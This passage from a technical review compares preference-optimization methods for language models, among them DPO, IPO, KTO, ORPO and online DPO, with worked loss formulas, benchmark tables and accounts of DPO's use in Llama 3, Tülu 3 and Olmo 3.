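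This theorem doesn't show that RLHF always performs better. A policy can be close to the reference policy in KL divergence and still make particular responses vastly more likely, so the local version of $C$ can also be large. Putting probability on unseen responses can also be correct. Song and colleagues give an example in which the model represents three responses as points on a line. If judges see only the first and middle responses and prefer the middle one, DPO favors the unseen response at the far end even more, which is the right choice if quality increases along the line.

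To test their explanation, they added a KL penalty to DPO and estimated it from new, unlabeled responses. The method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), needs sampling but no reward model. On Reddit summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate in comparable tests, so controlling drift explained only part of PPO's advantage.

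### How on-policy DPO improves its own coverage

DPO can also run online. In each round, the current policy generates pairs, a judge labels them, and a DPO update produces the next policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), Kim, Yun and colleagues explain why this helps. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the optimal one. Its responses then cover the relevant differences better, so the next batch is more informative.

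Let $C$ now measure how poorly the starting policy covers the optimal policy's responses, $R$ bound the distance between the two policies' weights, and $\varepsilon$ be the error that training should reach. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labeled pairs required are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

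With $C = 10^6$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs at least about 100 million pairs in the worst case, while on-policy training needs about 4.6 million. Both need roughly $C$ pairs to get started, because the first responses come from the same initial policy. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, an accurate judge, and a simplified policy class that contains the optimum.

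The offline bound applies to any method that learns from a fixed set of labeled pairs, including RLHF when its reward model isn't trained on new labels. PPO generates new responses, but scoring them with the old reward model adds no information about what people prefer. Song and colleagues' result is therefore about how sampling new responses helps control drift, while Kim and colleagues show that labeling new responses helps.

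### IPO: a finite target for every pair

Wolfe's July 2025 post does not mention Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) or Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), three well-known alternatives to the DPO loss.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective when labels are unanimous. Instead of a Bradley-Terry reward, it maximizes the probability that a response beats one drawn from the policy that generated the data, minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$. Writing $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for a response's log-ratio, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

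$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\left(\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The earlier example pair had log-ratios of $+1$ and $-0.5$, a difference of 1.5. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target is 5, so the loss is $(1.5-5)^2 = 12.25$ and training increases the difference. If the difference reached 7, IPO would pull it back toward 5, whereas DPO would keep increasing it with smaller and smaller updates.

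When two responses start out equally likely and everyone prefers the first, IPO's optimal policy chooses the first with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.993 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.622 for $\tau = 1$. DPO's optimal policy chooses it with probability 1 in both cases.

The drawback is that IPO has the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small difference in quality and weakens it for pairs with a large one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that even a perfect IPO loss can leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. If the reference policy's log-probability for the chosen response is 8 lower than for the rejected one, narrowing that gap by 5 leaves a gap of 3, so the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely.

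IPO does not solve the coverage problem. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, but in the data the first always beats the second, and the third never appears. With $\tau = 1$, the probabilities (0.622, 0.378, 0) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.9) both minimize the loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the first two. The original IPO experiments used only three or four possible actions, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that IPO trains better language models.

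### KTO: single responses labeled good or bad

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do away with preference pairs. Each training example is one response with a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The loss borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point:

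$$L_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much each kind of example counts, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever one applies to the current example. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. To avoid slow sampling, KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

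With both weights set to 1, $\beta$ to 0.1 and $z_0$ to 0, a desirable response with a log-ratio of $+1$ contributes $1-\sigma(0.1)\approx 0.475$ to the loss. If the policy reached that log-ratio through a broad drift that also raised $z_0$ to 1, the contribution would be 0.5, the same as for an unchanged policy. KTO therefore rewards changes specific to good responses.

The gradient becomes small for examples with very high or very low log-ratios. This can protect the policy from mislabeled examples, but the policy may also learn little from correct examples that are difficult.

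KTO can also handle very unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses, raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, and still outperformed DPO with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. *MR-Align* (2025) cites this tolerance of imbalance when it adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

### ORPO: no reference policy

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of SFT. When they trained a small model only on chosen responses, the rejected responses became more likely too, because both were in the same conversational style. ORPO adds a penalty for this to the SFT loss, so one training stage does both jobs:

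$$L_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\Big)\Big], \qquad o = \frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}$$

$L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual imitation loss on the chosen response, and $o_w$ and $o_l$ are the odds of the chosen and rejected responses. $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which prevents long responses from scoring lower just because of their length. If $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.667. Their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty before weighting is $-\log 0.6\approx 0.511$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.051 to an SFT loss of 0.693 per token.

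ORPO needs only one model in memory and no earlier SFT stage. It has no KL penalty, so the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimal policy does not apply to it. Instead, its SFT term keeps the policy close to the chosen responses.

### How the variants compare with DPO

The KTO and ORPO papers reached different conclusions about ORPO. Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The resulting model won 11.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr, the DPO-trained version of the same base model. The uncertainty was about one percentage point, so this was effectively a tie. ORPO's lead over DPO was much larger on the smaller Phi-2, at 6.4% against 0.8%. But their DPO baseline for Llama-2 produced output they could not evaluate, which suggests their DPO training was poorly tuned.

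Ethayarajh and colleagues compared all three methods by training the SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback:

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 36.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 47.5 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 29.5 |

KTO had the best score on every test, while ORPO beat DPO only on BIG-Bench Hard. But KTO's advantage depended on the model, and it had no significant lead over DPO on the Pythia models. These results date from 2024 and come from researchers testing their own methods, so they are weak evidence about which loss would work best on a current model. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

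## Experiments comparing DPO with PPO and online training, and its use in released models

The first experimental evidence that DPO can match PPO came from the 2023 DPO paper, in which Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using models with at most six billion parameters.

In the most controlled test, researchers trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO gained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

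The summarization test used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which one covered the important information better, and 54% when it also asked for conciseness. That seven-point difference is larger than DPO's four-point lead over PPO on the Reddit posts.

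The dialogue test, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, used "best of 128" as a rough substitute for PPO because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned Pythia model. This method samples 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did as well or better, with far less computation per answer. The evidence that DPO matches PPO itself therefore comes from two fairly narrow tasks.

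### PPO's lead and the effect of better data

Wolfe cites two 2024 studies as evidence of the performance gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning. In one, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model. They trained it with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. PPO's reward model learned from the same labeled pairs that DPO used.

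| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (human votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange (votes on web posts) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The starting model scored 56.8. PPO won on every dataset, but by an average of only 0.7 points, while moving from the worst dataset to the best added 6.3 points under either method. DPO with UltraFeedback also beat PPO with any of the other four datasets. (The Chatbot Arena dataset was only a third as large as the others, and training on it made the models much less safe.)

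The paper's abstract reports that high-quality preference data improved performance by up to 8%, and that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 8% is measured against a model with no preference training. The table gives a fairer comparison, and it still favors improving the data first. UltraFeedback's advantage seems to come from its labels. Annotators score qualities such as helpfulness separately, and the dataset's users can average the scores. This labeling method mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses.

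PPO's average lead was small, but the differences on individual skills were larger. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

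PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes the performance gap. Other researchers have therefore kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the data.

### The same loss on offline and online data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, the other study that Wolfe cites. They used the IPO loss throughout, so their results are only indirect evidence about DPO. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to stand in for human judgment and used it to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets. They trained the offline policy, which had 770 million parameters, directly on these pairs. For the online policy, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new responses as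 the policy generated them.

The researchers treated KL divergence from the SFT model as a budget and compared how good a policy online and offline training could each produce for a given amount of divergence. Both methods improved at first, then got worse as they overfitted to their imperfect training signals. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The comparison favored offline training in one respect, since the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training. However, the budget doesn't account for computation, and online training requires more of it.

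The gap is puzzling because both methods learned from the same golden labels. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run and used the collection as an offline dataset. In the original order, this reproduced the online run. When they shuffled the pairs thoroughly, most of the advantage disappeared on every dataset except Chatbot Arena, while a little shuffling did no harm.
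- **Response quality.** They built a dataset from the responses of a finished online policy, which were much better than the original ones. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the SFT model. Datasets in which at least one response per pair came from the SFT model worked better.
- **The form of the loss.** They replaced IPO with simple imitation of the better response in each pair. The gap remained on two of the three datasets they tested. With this loss, though, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.
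- **Model size.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap, but slowly.

The shuffling experiment qualifies the coverage theory described earlier. Even when a dataset contains the right responses, the policy may learn little from them if it trains on them at a point when it would rarely produce them. Training with the imitation loss did not have this problem, so the cause may be how offline data interact with losses that compare two responses.

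The researchers also asked whether the online method performed better because it had a better classifier. Its preference model did identify preferred responses more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward. But as classifiers, the offline policies themselves ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%, about chance, and still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little relation to the quality of the text, so a falling DPO loss is poor evidence that a model's answers are improving.

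Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a similar comparison with DPO itself. They trained Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses generated by a copy of the model. In offline training they never updated the copy, in semi-online training they updated it every few steps, and in online training they updated it at every step. For mathematics, they used a program to check the answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For chat, they paired the responses that a public reward model scored highest and lowest.

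They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value function with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt. The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from two GPT-4 judges. The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and chat.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge |
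|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 steps) | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

In this experiment, whether the data was online or offline mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. With the same loss, switching from offline to online data added 5 points in mathematics and 22 to 30 points in chat, depending on the judge. With online data, switching from DPO to GRPO changed the mathematics score by less than a point and lowered the chat scores by 5 to 8 points. But GRPO did better than online DPO on another chat test, Arena-Hard, when GPT-4o was the judge.

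The offline responses came from the starting model, so they matched the policy well when training began but less well as the policy changed. Refreshing them occasionally was enough to fix this. In mathematics, a refresh every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as fully online training. This supports Wolfe's remark that developers can keep much of the benefit of online training without generating new data at every step. A longer interval between refreshes also lets them generate many responses in parallel.

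The chat gains may be overstated because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and responses grew longer during online training, although both benchmarks are designed to correct for length. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the model's Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. When chat and math prompts were used together, the score reached 57.3%. Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, so the gaps could differ with other models.

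### Why new responses might help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online sampling has no advantage under ideal conditions. RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

In their experiments on Reddit summarization, by contrast, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's across a range of dataset sizes. They used identical settings for both and trained the explicit reward model from the same SFT checkpoint on the same pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with the reward model, and paired the best with the worst. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, with no new human labels.

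Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between checking and generating. Recognizing a good summary may require only a fairly simple rule, whereas writing one requires a good choice at every token. A limited dataset may be enough to learn the rule accurately but too small to learn to write good summaries directly. Online training first learns the rule, then searches for a policy that satisfies it. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out its best summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

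If the explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the task was to write two-word summaries, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. The second used ordinary summaries but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a human-written reference summary the model reproduces in order. A reward model can predict this score well only if it has learned the reference, and a model that has learned the reference can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, but an extra pass of offline training raised the score slightly, which shows that the models could still improve.

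These predictions succeeded, but the two-word result also fits the coverage theory, since a dataset can cover a much larger share of the plausible two-word answers. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues raises a further difficulty, because DPO's implicit reward learned to check answers even though the model did not learn to generate them.

Online data help some models more than others. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Sun, Li and colleagues report that responses sampled from the current policy were three times as effective as static data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. They propose that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs diverse examples to acquire the preferences and later needs high-quality examples to refine them. If they are right, a developer with a weak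 starting model might do better to begin with other models' responses and switch to the policy's own later. The large online gains in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment would then be partly due to starting with a model that Meta had already tuned on preferences.

### DPO in released models

Early models trained with DPO included Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct, which Ivison and colleagues list as high-performing. Meta then used DPO at a much larger scale in 2024 for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. Its engineers ran six rounds of SFT and DPO, mainly using recent preference data collected from the best models of earlier rounds. This made the process closer to semi-online training than to DPO on a fixed public dataset. Meta also tried PPO and reported that DPO needed less computation and performed better, especially at following instructions.

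Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The preference pairs combined responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model with responses from other models. Five months earlier, several of its developers had recommended PPO in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues. Their choice of DPO suggests that a small advantage in quality does not always justify the extra resources PPO requires.

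The institute kept the same order of stages for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 in 2025, with a variant of GRPO in the last stage. The DPO pairs came from models other than the policy, with a large Qwen model generating the chosen responses and a much smaller one generating the rejected ones. Offline data can therefore still be useful in a modern recipe, particularly when online training follows.

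Adoption on this scale shows that DPO works on large models, and works well enough to justify the resources it takes. It is weaker evidence about how DPO compares with the alternatives, because developers also consider computing budgets, existing code and tuning time when they choose a method. A finished model's scores also reflect every stage of its training, so DPO alone cannot explain the success of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. Meta's direct trial of PPO is more informative, but its result depended on how well Meta tuned each method.

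Wolfe calls DPO "heavily used" in his post, but in a comment under it, whose wording identifies him as the post's author, he writes that its use has "declined a lot" since its introduction. He still considers it useful for cheap polishing, such as adjusting format and style or fixing small problems. He writes that PPO now takes up much more of post-training, even for open models, and "does all the heavy lifting". An unnamed commenter replies that DPO is the simplest baseline and often the strongest option for small teams, citing Tülu 3, and bets that the default should now be to run DPO after reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would reverse the order used in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

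The decline doesn't necessarily mean that DPO has become worse at learning preferences. Developers have shifted much of their effort to reasoning and to agents that carry out tasks, where programs can often check the results and reinforcement learning can use those checks directly. Wolfe's 2026 overview of reinforcement learning reflects this shift by presenting RLHF and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the two main forms of such training. Its opening chapters, on the fundamentals and the simplest policy gradient algorithms, do not mention DPO, but this is weak evidence of decline because those chapters cover methods that learn from newly sampled responses.
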